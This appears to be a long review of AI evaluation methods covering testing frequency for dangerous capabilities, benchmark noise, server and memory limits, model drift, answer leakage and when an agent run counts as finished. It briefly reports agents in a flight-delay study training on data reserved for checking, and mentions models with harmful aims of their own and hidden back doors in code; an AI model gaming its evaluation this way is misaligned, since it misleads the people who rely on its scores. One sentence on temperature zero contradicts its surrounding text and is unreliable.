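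Uncertainty about the pace of progress makes this division hard. Evaluators have to guess how capable the next model will be from earlier estimates, which are probably already too low, so their errors can accumulate. Competition makes it harder still, since developers in a race leave less time for testing and spend less on new tests. In a simulation of such a race, the early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but a large bias appears just past the threshold, so society could easily believe it understands the danger until shortly before the estimates become unreliable.

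In this theoretical model, old results carry over, so testing a new AI system adds information only through tests for levels of danger between the old system's and the new one's. Running a weak set of tests weekly instead of monthly would not make up for its gaps. An evaluator with money for either more frequent tests or better ones should probably fill the gaps first.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated these detection rates for real tests. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that they could not convert the results into detection rates. They also acknowledge their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

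### Testing more often as training proceeds

A large training run can take a model well past the previous frontier, so some tests need to happen during the run. Hillebrandt (2023) proposed a schedule in a short forum post, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*. A developer with a new algorithm or dataset would first train a model with far less computing power than the previous frontier model used, then pause to test it. If it was already much better than the frontier model, the developer would stop.

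Otherwise training would continue, and after 10²² floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), automatic tests would run at shorter and shorter intervals. Software would stop the run if it found a sudden jump, or if early results suggested that the model would go far beyond the frontier.

Hillebrandt wrote that developers were testing at steady or even lengthening intervals. Lengthening intervals are a problem with schedules based on multiples of compute. If a run uses compute at a constant speed, the last doubling takes the second half of the training time, so a developer who tests at every doubling runs no test between the halfway point and the end. With a test at every fourfold increase, the last gap can cover three quarters of the run, including the period when the model is strongest.

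More tests also mean more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a jump that isn't there, 20 tests have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Hillebrandt wants developers to set an error rate in advance and correct for the number of tests. Allowing each test a false-alarm rate of only 0.25% would lower the chance of any false alarm in 20 tests to about 5%, but a test that strict is more likely to miss a real jump.

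Deciding what to measure is the harder problem. Developers can easily track loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated, throughout training. But Hillebrandt notes that loss improves early while useful skills lag behind, so a smooth loss curve may not show that a skill is about to appear. Testing skills directly takes more resources. Hillebrandt suggests studying whether loss can predict the results of such tests, but his post reports no experiments.

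### Whether warning signs come first

All of these schedules rely on evaluators noticing warning signs before a model becomes dangerous. Evaluators look for precursors, easier skills that they expect a model to acquire on the way to a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that developers cannot currently justify this expectation.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which a precursor skill can fail to give warning of a dangerous one. The precursor may appear so shortly before the dangerous skill that no test falls in between. Or the dangerous skill may appear without the precursor, or at the same time, for example because both depend on some third ability. The paper points out that no method exists for predicting how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

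More frequent testing can give warning of a dangerous skill only if a precursor appears before it. Suppose a model shows the precursor at some level of compute and the dangerous skill at 1.5 times that level. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase in compute, and the tests are equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the gap, the chance that one falls inside it is log(1.5)/log(4), or 29%. Testing at every 1.5-fold increase would guarantee a warning.

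The objection is stronger against a claim that a model is certainly safe until the next test than against using precursors as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart themselves expect a model to learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Similarly, a long cyberattack has many steps, and a model will probably be able to complete some of them before it can complete them all. Precursors seem less likely for a skill that depends on a single insight.

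How often to test also depends on when the harm could occur. A thorough test after training can be early enough to prevent misuse, because the developer can still decide not to release the model, provided nobody steals it first. Barnett and Thiergart share Hobbhahn's concern that a test after training may be too late for a model with harmful aims of its own.

### Balancing the cost of tests against the cost of errors

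A company with a product in use can decide how often to test more easily, because it can estimate the financial cost of both testing and being wrong. In the preliminary working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) derive the best testing interval for such a company.

They assume that the agent's reliability drifts unpredictably from week to week, as likely up as down. The variance of this drift is q per week. Right after a test, the company's estimate of the agent's reliability has some remaining variance P₀, and after s more weeks the variance is P₀ + qs. A test costs c, and each unit of variance costs the company κ per week through worse decisions. If the company tests every h weeks, its average weekly cost is:

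cost per week = c/h + κ(P₀ + qh/2)

The first term is the cost of testing, which falls as tests get rarer. The second is the loss from acting on old information. The extra variance grows from zero to qh between tests, so the second term includes its average, qh/2.

If each test is precise, P₀ is small and hardly depends on h. The cost is then lowest where the savings from testing less often exactly balance the added cost of errors, which is where c/h² = κq/2. This gives:

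best interval = √(2c / (κq))

A hypothetical company with c = 8, κ = 100 and q = 0.01 has a best interval of √(16/1), or four weeks. If the agent's drift quadruples to q = 0.04, the best interval halves to two weeks. Because of the square root, the interval changes proportionally less than c, κ or q.

The square root also keeps the cost of mistakes fairly low. With a four-week interval, the invented company pays 2 per week for testing and 2 for drift, a total of 4. At two or eight weeks, it would pay 5. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two therefore costs only 25% more, so even a rough estimate of q is useful.

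If the test itself is noisy, P₀ does depend on the interval. With a sampling variance of R per test, Zhang and Esposito show that it settles at:

P₀ = (√((qh)² + 4qhR) − qh) / 2

The best interval is then somewhat shorter than the simple formula gives. If the invented company's tests have a sampling variance of 0.04, equal to the variance that four weeks of drift adds, its best interval falls from 4 weeks to about 3.4.

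In this model, a test has value only if its result could change what the company does. If the company can't repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, testing uses resources without any benefit. For safety tests, the equivalent of a repair would be a delayed release, a new safeguard or a halt to training. If a developer would release its AI model whatever the result, testing more often wouldn't improve its own decisions, although the results may still help outsiders.

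Zhang and Esposito applied the model to an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 real interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent improved over the whole period (0.53). Zhang and Esposito therefore had to remove the effects of differences between reviewers before measuring drift.

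The drift that the company's records did not explain had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, so its weekly variance, q, was about 0.0074. A company that stopped testing could no longer tell whether a large change had happened once its uncertainty was as large as the change. The largest change observed around a software update was 0.20 standard deviations. With a starting variance of about 0.003, the uncertainty reaches that size after (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074, or about five weeks.

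The 95% interval for the five-week figure runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate the rate of drift precisely. The agent's reliability also changed in a few steps instead of drifting steadily. The estimate of the remaining drift was zero after adjusting for the software updates and one unexplained step in late May, although the data were still compatible with quite a lot of drift. The five-week figure is best read as a rough warning for this one product.

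They did not calculate a best interval because they knew neither the full cost of a batch nor the cost of errors. But the formula can also show how costly errors must be for a given interval to be best. The company paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 a fortnight. If that was the whole cost of a batch, fortnightly testing would be best when κ is about $243,000. An error of 0.20 standard deviations would then cost about $10,000 a week (0.20² × $243,000). A manager could judge whether that cost is realistic more easily than they could choose an interval directly.

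### Why rare and severe risks need a different rule

The formula works for a product that the company can repair and that fails often, a little at a time. A model that might help someone attack a power grid differs from such a product in several ways.

The first difference is how much harm an error does. The formula penalizes overestimates and underestimates of reliability equally, and the penalty grows smoothly with the size of the error. With a dangerous capability, an overestimate may delay a release by a month, while an underestimate may contribute to an irreversible disaster. If an evaluator tries to represent this with a huge κ, the formula stops being useful. Raising κ by a factor of 10,000 shortens the invented company's interval between tests from four weeks to less than seven hours, which is less time than many of the tests take.

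Capabilities tend to grow, but the formula assumes they drift in no particular direction. If a capability rises by a steady g per week and the evaluator keeps relying on the last result, the error reaches gh after h weeks, and its square averages g²h²/3 over that interval. The best interval is then the cube root of 3c/(2κg²). With the same c and κ as before and growth of 0.1 per week, it is about 2.3 weeks instead of four. An evaluator who predicts the growth correctly can wait longer, but then depends on the trend continuing.

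There is also little data on severe harm. Micro1 had thousands of scored interviews and could check the trend against the number of complaints candidates filed. A developer has no comparable count of catastrophes, and waiting for catastrophes to happen in order to calibrate the tests would defeat the tests' purpose.

For these risks it makes more sense to start from the safety margin. The evaluator picks a cautious doubling time, subtracts the time needed to test and respond, and treats what is left as the longest acceptable interval. This method avoids having to put a price on a catastrophe, but the evaluator must know the capability level at which the danger begins. A sudden jump in capability can still pass that level between tests.

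### Fixed intervals and event triggers

Evaluators can test on a fixed schedule or after an event such as a new checkpoint, a new tool or a software update. Testing right after an event detects the resulting change immediately, while scheduled tests detect it late, on average by half the interval between tests. But as with OpenAI's rules, testing after events requires someone to notice them.

The interview agent's largest shift came between May 21 and June 1, seven weeks after the last recorded update, and nothing in the company's records explained it. A company that tested only after recorded updates would have run no test between mid-April and mid-July, so it would not have detected the shift for about six weeks. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether the cause was an unrecorded change to the agent, a silent update by the company that supplied its model, or a different mix of candidates.

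One suggestion is to test after every update and to base the regular schedule only on drift that the updates don't explain. A company that records every change and uses a fixed version of its model can then wait longer between regular tests. For dangerous capabilities, a new checkpoint or tool should also trigger a test, and a fixed deadline for the next test covers changes that nobody reported to the evaluator, such as a better scaffold built elsewhere.

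### Cheaper tests between full runs

Full agent tests are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports data from a public leaderboard, where one run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. The most expensive run on GAIA, a test of general assistants, cost $2,829. Tests of dangerous skills can cost far more, so evaluators need something cheaper to run between full tests.

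One option is to run only some of the tasks. Ndzomga keeps the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. If the chance of success on a task is p, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a task with even odds and less than 0.05 for one that 95% of agents solve. On seven benchmarks, this rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the agents in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 (1 is a perfect match).

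The smaller sets were much worse at predicting the actual scores. Across the selection methods Ndzomga tried, the best predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the data included other agents with the same scaffold, but only 65% when the scaffold was new. Ndzomga therefore advises against using a subset to make claims about absolute capability, which a safety threshold requires.

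The subset also leaves out the hardest tasks. Tasks that almost no agent can solve add mostly noise to a ranking, and a set made up of the hardest tasks ranked agents worst of all. But the first success on a task that every earlier model failed may be the warning a safety evaluator is looking for, so a safety version of this method should keep some of the hardest tasks in every round.

A second option is to predict agent scores from short questions that need no tools. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 14 models to select 100 such questions for each of four agent benchmarks. It then predicted each model's agent scores with a formula fitted to the other 13. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models about 84% of the time. The questions cost less than 1% as much to run as the full agent tests.

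Song and colleagues suggest using the method to check training checkpoints more often and to decide which models deserve a full test. That would suit Hillebrandt's schedule, but they used 14 finished models, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on a model that is still being trained. The benchmarks also covered software work and general research questions, not dangerous skills. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for a model unlike the ones they used, and a model with a new and worrying ability would probably be unlike them.

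Under Zhang and Esposito's formula, if a test costs 1% as much as the full test and is just as accurate, the best interval between tests is a tenth as long, so four weeks becomes about three days. Real proxy tests are less accurate, so they can't replace full tests on that schedule. An evaluator could still run a proxy on every checkpoint and start a full test whenever the predicted score rises by clearly more than the proxy's usual error.

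A proxy that shows no change is weaker evidence than one that shows a change. GPT-4 Turbo would have given much the same answers to short questions before and after Project Naptime, even though its success at exploiting memory flaws rose from 5% to 71%. The full test therefore needs a fixed deadline, even if the proxies show no change. Ndzomga likewise reserves full runs for occasional checks and for large jumps in capability, which can quickly make the chosen subset of tasks outdated.

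## Does the hour or date of a run change the score?

An agent tested on Monday and again on Thursday will usually get two different scores, even if neither the agent nor the test has changed. To tell whether the day affected the score, the evaluator has to know how much scores vary by chance.

A difference of a few points can matter because the best models tend to score within a few points of each other. On 77 live-web tasks such as comparing products and planning trips, *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found two Claude models tied for first place at 54.55%, followed by two OpenAI models at 49.35% and another Claude model at 48.05%. The gaps are similar on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks that Snorkel AI helped to build. The leaderboard beside the company's announcement, *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), puts the top three agents on the later version 4.1 at 71.2%,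 65.8% and 65.8%. Neighbours at the top of these tables are between zero and about five points apart, so an effect of more than five points could reverse the order of almost any two neighbours.

### How far identical runs differ by chance

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three open models, each with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, making twelve setups. Each setup attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of a setup's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so chance alone can produce a difference larger than the gap between leading models.

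The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Ten random draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so the observed ranges are about as wide as expected. A five-point difference between the best and worst of ten runs is no reason to suspect server problems.

An evaluator can use the standard deviation to work out how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about this many full runs of the benchmark:

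runs per side = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

If the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs in each group, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. An evaluator who suspects that scores drop two points in the afternoon would need nine full runs in the afternoon and nine in the morning. A benchmark with 50 similar tasks instead of 500 has about three times the standard deviation, so detecting a two-point difference would take about 90 runs in each group.

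Chance can matter even more when the test is a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. They ran six combinations of scaffold and model 52 times each, and a typical combination's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs. The average scores of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

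Very little of this variation came from the scoring. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the finished programs, the scores changed by about 0.0002. But the remaining variation may not all be chance. The models ran on other companies' servers, where the exact version, the load and the routing of requests can change at any time, and the measured spread includes the effects of any such changes.

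Their test of a larger model shows how timing can affect a comparison unnoticed. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of seven standard errors, but they had run the smaller model the day before. Any change in the servers overnight would have contributed to this difference, and more runs on those two days could not have removed its effect.

### Why a model at temperature zero still varies

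A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

In practice, the hour or date of a run doesn't change the score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero with the same scaffold.

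One reason is that computers round the results of calculations, so the order of additions can affect the total. A computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Servers process requests from several users together, and the size of the group can change the order of additions inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

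Other customers' traffic can change an agent's answer even at temperature zero. The evaluator therefore can't reproduce a run exactly, though this doesn't make the answers worse on average.

A single different word can then change the rest of the run. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a function to Django, a framework for building websites. Its output was identical for the first 93 tokens. It then wrote a plan to search for a particular piece of code in one run, and to check the source code more generally in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

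Setting the temperature to zero only delays the point at which repeated runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, pairs of runs typically first differed at token 5 at its normal temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Both are within the first 1% of a run. Temperature zero also reduced the model's success rate with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%, though Devstral-2 showed no clear change. An evaluator who uses temperature zero to make a safety test repeatable may seriously underestimate what the model can do.

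### How a busy server can lower a score

Rounding differences can help or hurt an agent, but slow replies under a time limit can only hurt it. Suppose a task takes 60 model calls, the agent runs a 15-second command after each reply, and the evaluator stops the run after 30 minutes.

| Time per reply | Time per step | Time needed for 60 steps | Steps finished in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 minutes | 60 |
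| 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 minutes | 60 |
| 20 seconds | 35 seconds | 35 minutes | 51 |
| 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 45 minutes | 40 |

With 10-second replies, the agent finishes five minutes early. With 20-second replies, it runs out of time nine steps before the end, often before it has tested its repair and corrected mistakes. The model would have written the same code in both cases, but with the slower replies its work is scored before it is finished.

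The effect on the benchmark score depends on how many runs are close to the time limit. If an agent would solve 60% of tasks with plenty of time, and one in ten of those successes needs more than 51 steps, the slower replies lower its score by six points, which is more than the usual gap between leading models. With a one-hour limit, the same delay would not change the result of a 60-step run.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by limiting the number of steps or the cost instead of the time. Huang and colleagues set a generous time limit of 50 minutes per turn. If a timeout or technical failure interrupts an attempt, they discard it and try again until an attempt finishes without interruption. This keeps server trouble from lowering an agent's score, but it also gives another chance to an agent that ran out of time because it was stuck.

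Heavy load might also make the replies themselves worse. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, list several ways a provider could save computing power at busy times. It could shorten the user's input, let the model choose from fewer words, or send requests to a compressed copy of the model that stores its numbers less precisely. All of these can reduce quality, but the paper has no evidence that any provider uses them at busy times.

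### What machine limits do to a score

An agent also depends on the machine that runs its commands. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Under the strictest setting, each container got exactly that amount, and the system shut it down as soon as it used more. The loosest setting had no cap.

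The score was six points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting (p < 0.01). Infrastructure errors, which are failures of the systems around the agent, fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The agent scored higher partly because fewer of its runs crashed, but that did not account for the whole difference.

Raising the cap to three times the recommended amount cut errors to 2.1% without clearly changing the score (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap cut errors by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four points. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, the drop in crashes would explain less than half of that rise.

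The rest came from approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models start by installing many software packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in tools, which works under either limit. The memory limit therefore affects which approaches can succeed.

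Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, which Anthropic expected because these tasks need less of it. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. That is well below the larger gaps between leading models, but it could still reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

This experiment varied the machine limits, not the time of day. It is still relevant to timing because some systems, including the one used for the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, let a container temporarily use spare memory. If the amount of spare memory depends on what else is running, including the evaluation's own parallel runs, an agent could have more memory at night than at noon without the evaluator changing anything.

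Anthropic also observed that success rates fluctuate with the time of day, and suspects that slower replies at busy times are the cause. It did not measure the size of the effect, so the evidence is anecdotal. The explanation is plausible because slower replies let an agent do less within a time limit, but a few memorable bad runs could also give this impression by chance.

Anthropic points out that a model's developer can reserve machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. An outside evaluator who has only three days with a model may have to accept results from an afternoon when the machines were busy.

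Anthropic recommends specifying, for each task, both the resources a container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system shuts it down. Evaluators should set the two so that scores are about the same at both levels. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the guaranteed amount achieved this. Evaluators should also publish both numbers, because the right multiple will differ between benchmarks. Until that is normal practice, Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the setups are documented and matched. It also suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days.

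Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted the method for version 4.0. They first gave each task far more time, memory and processing power than it should need, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors come from the models, for example when a model refuses a task.

### Do scores follow a daily or weekly cycle?

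In the most direct search for such a cycle, Tschisgale and Wulff asked the same dated version of GPT-4o a single physics question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The model had to identify which of four statements about batteries and light bulbs were correct, and it could earn a quarter of a point on each. Its 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 points.

Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which splits a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths. Six waves, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, passed their significance test. Together they accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages, and the combined wave rose and fell by 0.139, or 14% of the full scale. If agent scores moved that much during a week, the time of the test would affect the score far more than the choice between two leading models.

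There are good reasons to doubt that the cycle is real. The significance test allowed a 5% false-alarm rate at each of roughly 87 frequencies, with no correction for the number tested. Chance alone would be expected to produce about four significant results, close to the six found. None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week, which should produce waves at 21 and 28 hours. They found one at 21.0 hours, but the other was at 30.9.

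Chance alone could also account for nearly all the variation in the averages. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten answers should have a variance of about 0.0068 by chance (0.260²/10). The published figures for the six waves imply an actual variance of about 0.0069, which leaves very little for a daily or weekly cycle to explain. An analysis that picks the strongest of many random waves will always seem to explain some of the variance.

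Timing made almost no difference in a study with a larger set of questions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They asked every question five times through the chat website and five times through the API, which software uses to connect to the models. The hour of the day explained less than 0.11% of the variation in results, and the day of the week less than 0.04%.

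Even these small percentages can mean noticeable differences in score, because single answers vary so much by chance. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, 0.11% of the variance in single answers corresponds to a standard deviation between hours of about 1.3 points (√(0.0011 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.013). The null result therefore makes large daily swings unlikely but does not rule out a swing of a point or two. For comparison, answers through the API scored 3.4 points higher on average than answers through the website.

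Both studies asked single questions, so they could not detect an effect that works by using up an agent's time. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) tested an agent running GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. Replies were faster at the weekend, probably because fewer people were using the service, but the average quality of the results was fairly stable. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation. The quality averages cover only successful runs, so they would not show an effect that makes runs fail.

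The evidence so far suggests that models don't become noticeably worse at answering questions at particular hours. We don't yet know whether agents with tight time limits do. An evaluator could find out by running one agent every few hours for several weeks, with a time limit on half of the runs and a step limit on the rest. If slow replies are the cause, scores should vary much more with the hour in the runs with a time limit.

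### Models that change under the same name

A hosted model may itself change over weeks or months, because users send requests to a name and the company decides what software answers them. Some names refer to a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. The physics study tested a dated version of GPT-4o, whose scores showed no clear trend over almost three months (p = 0.30).

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested whether three models kept the same shopping habits. They built an artificial online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. In each of about 4,000 trials per model, they shuffled the positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels at random, then let the agent choose. They ran the experiment in early August 2025 and repeated it in late September with the same instructions.

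Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row grew stronger. In Allouah and colleagues' statistical model, Gemini's coefficient for that row rose from 0.344 to 0.659. With eight identical products, the agent would therefore choose one from the top row about 59% of the time in August and 66% in September.

The change is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even though the study compared many coefficients. The shop had not changed, so the most likely explanation is a change in the model or in how Google ran it, but the study can't show which. The study also measured preferences rather than ability, so nobody can convert the result into points on a capability test. It does show that a model's behaviour can change within two months under the same name.

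Openly announced updates can have larger effects. During the same project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release clearly favoured the top. One washing machine's share of purchases fell by 25.6 percentage points. Google had also begun to retire the preview, so an evaluator who had tested only that version could no longer repeat the test.

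### Websites and software that change

Tests on the live web can change even if the model doesn't. In EverydayBench, an agent might recommend a bag that costs less than $75 and cite the shop's page. A second language model then checks the recommendation against the current version of that page. If the price has risen to $80 by then, a recommendation that was correct when the agent made it is now wrong.

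Huang and colleagues measured how quickly this happens. They collected one set of answers to all 77 tasks and had the same answers judged again later. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Inconsistent judging can't explain the fall, since five judgments of one set of answers against the same evidence differed by less than one point.

The 30-day loss of 7.6 points is larger than the gaps between the leading models, so comparing a new agent's fresh answers with an old agent's month-old answers would be a serious mistake, even if the same judge scored both on the same afternoon.

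New runs did not show this decline. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and had the answers judged promptly each time. The scores changed only slightly, and the three agents stayed in the same order. On single tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between two agents (87.4%) came out the same way both times. Changes on the web had made old answers outdated without making the tasks noticeably harder. This is encouraging for tests on the live web, but the evidence is limited to three agents and one month.

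Coding tasks can also break over time, because they often download software that other people keep updating. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 tasks in version 2.0. After the repairs, agents solved some tasks that none had solved before. The largest gains came from tasks that agents had failed because outside software had changed, the machine limits were wrong, or the instructions were faulty. The update repaired all of these together, so it doesn't show how much the software changes alone had lowered scores. But a task that has become impossible lowers every agent's score and hides any difference between agents on that task.

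Even a test that never changes can reflect only the period its data came from. In the flight-delay study, the agents tuned their programs on flights from 2005 and 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried the finished programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained. The larger model's advantage also shrank, to less than half the standard deviation between runs.

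### Answers that become public

Scores fall over time as tasks become outdated and rise as answers leak. People discuss benchmark problems and publish solutions online, and developers train new models on text from the internet. Wang and colleagues list such contamination among the known causes of inflated benchmark scores. A model can't learn the answers this way once its training is finished, but an agent with web access can look them up during the test. Its score can then rise from one month to the next without any change to the model or the tasks.

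The size of the effect depends on how many answers have leaked and how hard the tasks were:

rise in score = share of tasks leaked × (success with the answer − success without it)

Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks without seeing the answers, and every task whose answer it has seen. If 5% of the answers leak, its score rises by two points. For a five-point rise, 12.5% of the answers would have to leak. If the test measures a dangerous skill the agent doesn't have, it would score zero without a leak, so a 5% leak adds five points. An evaluator could easily mistake those successes for the first sign of a new ability.

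None of these studies measured how quickly answers leak as a benchmark gets older, but the flight-delay study shows what agents can gain by using data in ways the rules forbid. In 10 of the 312 runs in its main comparison, the agent's program trained on labelled data meant only for checking, or used information from the batch of flights it had to predict. These 10 runs included the seven highest scores. The best of them scored 0.8293, compared with 0.7695 for the best run that followed the rules. The agents in these runs had not seen the hidden test answers, and access to those could have raised their scores even more.

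Excluding the ten runs hardly changed the differences between the average scores. But a few runs with improper access matter much more when an evaluator keeps the best of many attempts, as safety evaluators often do.

Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up answers. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did this by letting each container connect only to the model. But blocking access doesn't help if a newer model has already seen the answers in training. The effects of leaks and outdated tasks can also cancel out. If broken software lowers an agent's score by three points and leaked answers raise it by three, the score stays the same, and the benchmark looks stable although it no longer measures what it did a year earlier.

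## When is a run finished, and is it separate from the others?

An agent's last action can take effect after the agent has stopped working. Suppose an agent in a customer service test has to change the delivery address on an order. It sends the change to a database service, which confirms receipt but applies the change 30 seconds later. The agent reports that the job is done, and the run reaches its endpoint before the address changes.

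A scorer will record a failure if it reads the database immediately and finds the old address, but a success for the same work by the agent if it waits a minute and finds the new one.

The late change can also affect the next run. If the evaluator starts a second attempt at the same task ten seconds later on the same database, the first agent's change will arrive while the second agent is working. The second run may then pass even if its agent does nothing.

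### Finality and separation

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, describe two conditions that must hold before a score can count as the final result of a separate attempt. Outcome finality means that nothing still pending can change the result after the evaluator has scored it. Cross-run separation, which they call cross-unit separation, means that one run cannot change another run's starting conditions or outcome. Either condition can hold without the other, as the address example shows:

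| | Both runs use one database | Each run has its own database |
|---|---|---|
| Scored immediately | Result may still change; next run affected | Result may still change; next run unaffected |
| Scored after the change arrives | Result final; next run affected | Result final; next run unaffected |

Restoring the database between runs helps only if no change from the earlier run is still pending. If the evaluator puts the old address back 10 seconds after the endpoint, the pending change will overwrite it 20 seconds later. Before the reset, the evaluator has to wait for the change to arrive, or cancel it and confirm that it can no longer happen.

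Whether the immediate score is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An immediate check is enough to show whether the new address was in the database when the agent stopped. The evaluator may have to wait a day to find out whether the change happened within 24 hours. Similarly, a limit of 30 actions is part of the task if the question is whether the agent can succeed within 30 actions. If the evaluator just stops watching after 30 actions, work that the agent has already started may still succeed.

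Engineers have long faced this problem in distributed systems, where several computers work together. One computer can be idle while a message it sent is still on its way to another, so engineers have to check the whole system before concluding that the work is finished. In an agent test, the evaluator can usually see what the agent is doing clearly, but can see what the services it called are doing much less clearly.

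Casheekar and Tangirala propose that an evaluator call a result final only after blocking each pending operation, following it until its result is known, or showing that it can't affect the score. For example, if a task requires three refunds and one has definitely failed, the run has failed whatever happens to a refund that is still pending.

If none of these is possible, the evaluator should report the run as unresolved. With 60 successes, 30 failures and 10 unresolved runs, the success rate is between 60% and 70%. A range is less convenient than a single number, but counting the ten unresolved runs as failures would hide the uncertainty.

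### A replay with fixed agent actions

To show both problems under controlled conditions, Casheekar and Tangirala replayed fixed sequences of tool calls without using a language model. They took the tasks and tools from AgentDojo, an agent benchmark. A small service on their own computer applied each write (a change to stored data) after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They did 50 runs at each delay under each scoring policy, for a total of 200 runs per policy.

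Immediate scoring recorded 50 successes in 200 runs, all in runs with no delay. Scoring after each write finished recorded 200 successes in 200 runs. In a control where every write finished before the tool replied, the scoring policy made no difference in any of 600 runs.

Under another policy, the software cancelled any write that was still pending and confirmed the cancellation before scoring. This also recorded 50 successes and 150 failures, but the failures were final. Under immediate scoring, the same 150 runs would have counted as successes if scored a fraction of a second later. Cancellation makes a result final by stopping the pending write, so it can't show whether the agent's request would have worked.

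The test of separation replayed runs in pairs. Run A scheduled a write, and run B passed if the service still held B's starting value when the scorer read it. When the two runs shared the service's stored data, A changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs. In the other 50 pairs, A's write had no delay, so it finished before B started and B's setup overwrote it. An ordinary setup step therefore removes finished writes but doesn't stop pending ones.

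Two remedies each prevented A from affecting B in all 200 pairs. In the first, the two runs stored their values under separate names, a technique called namespacing. In the second, the software waited for A's write to finish, then restored B's starting value and checked it before B began.

The delays and the shared data were part of the design, so these counts don't show how often either problem occurs in real benchmarks. Immediate scoring failed in three quarters of the runs because three of the four delays were longer than zero. If nine out of ten delays had been longer than zero, it would have failed in 90% of the runs. The replay shows how the two errors arise and that the remedies work on this simple service.

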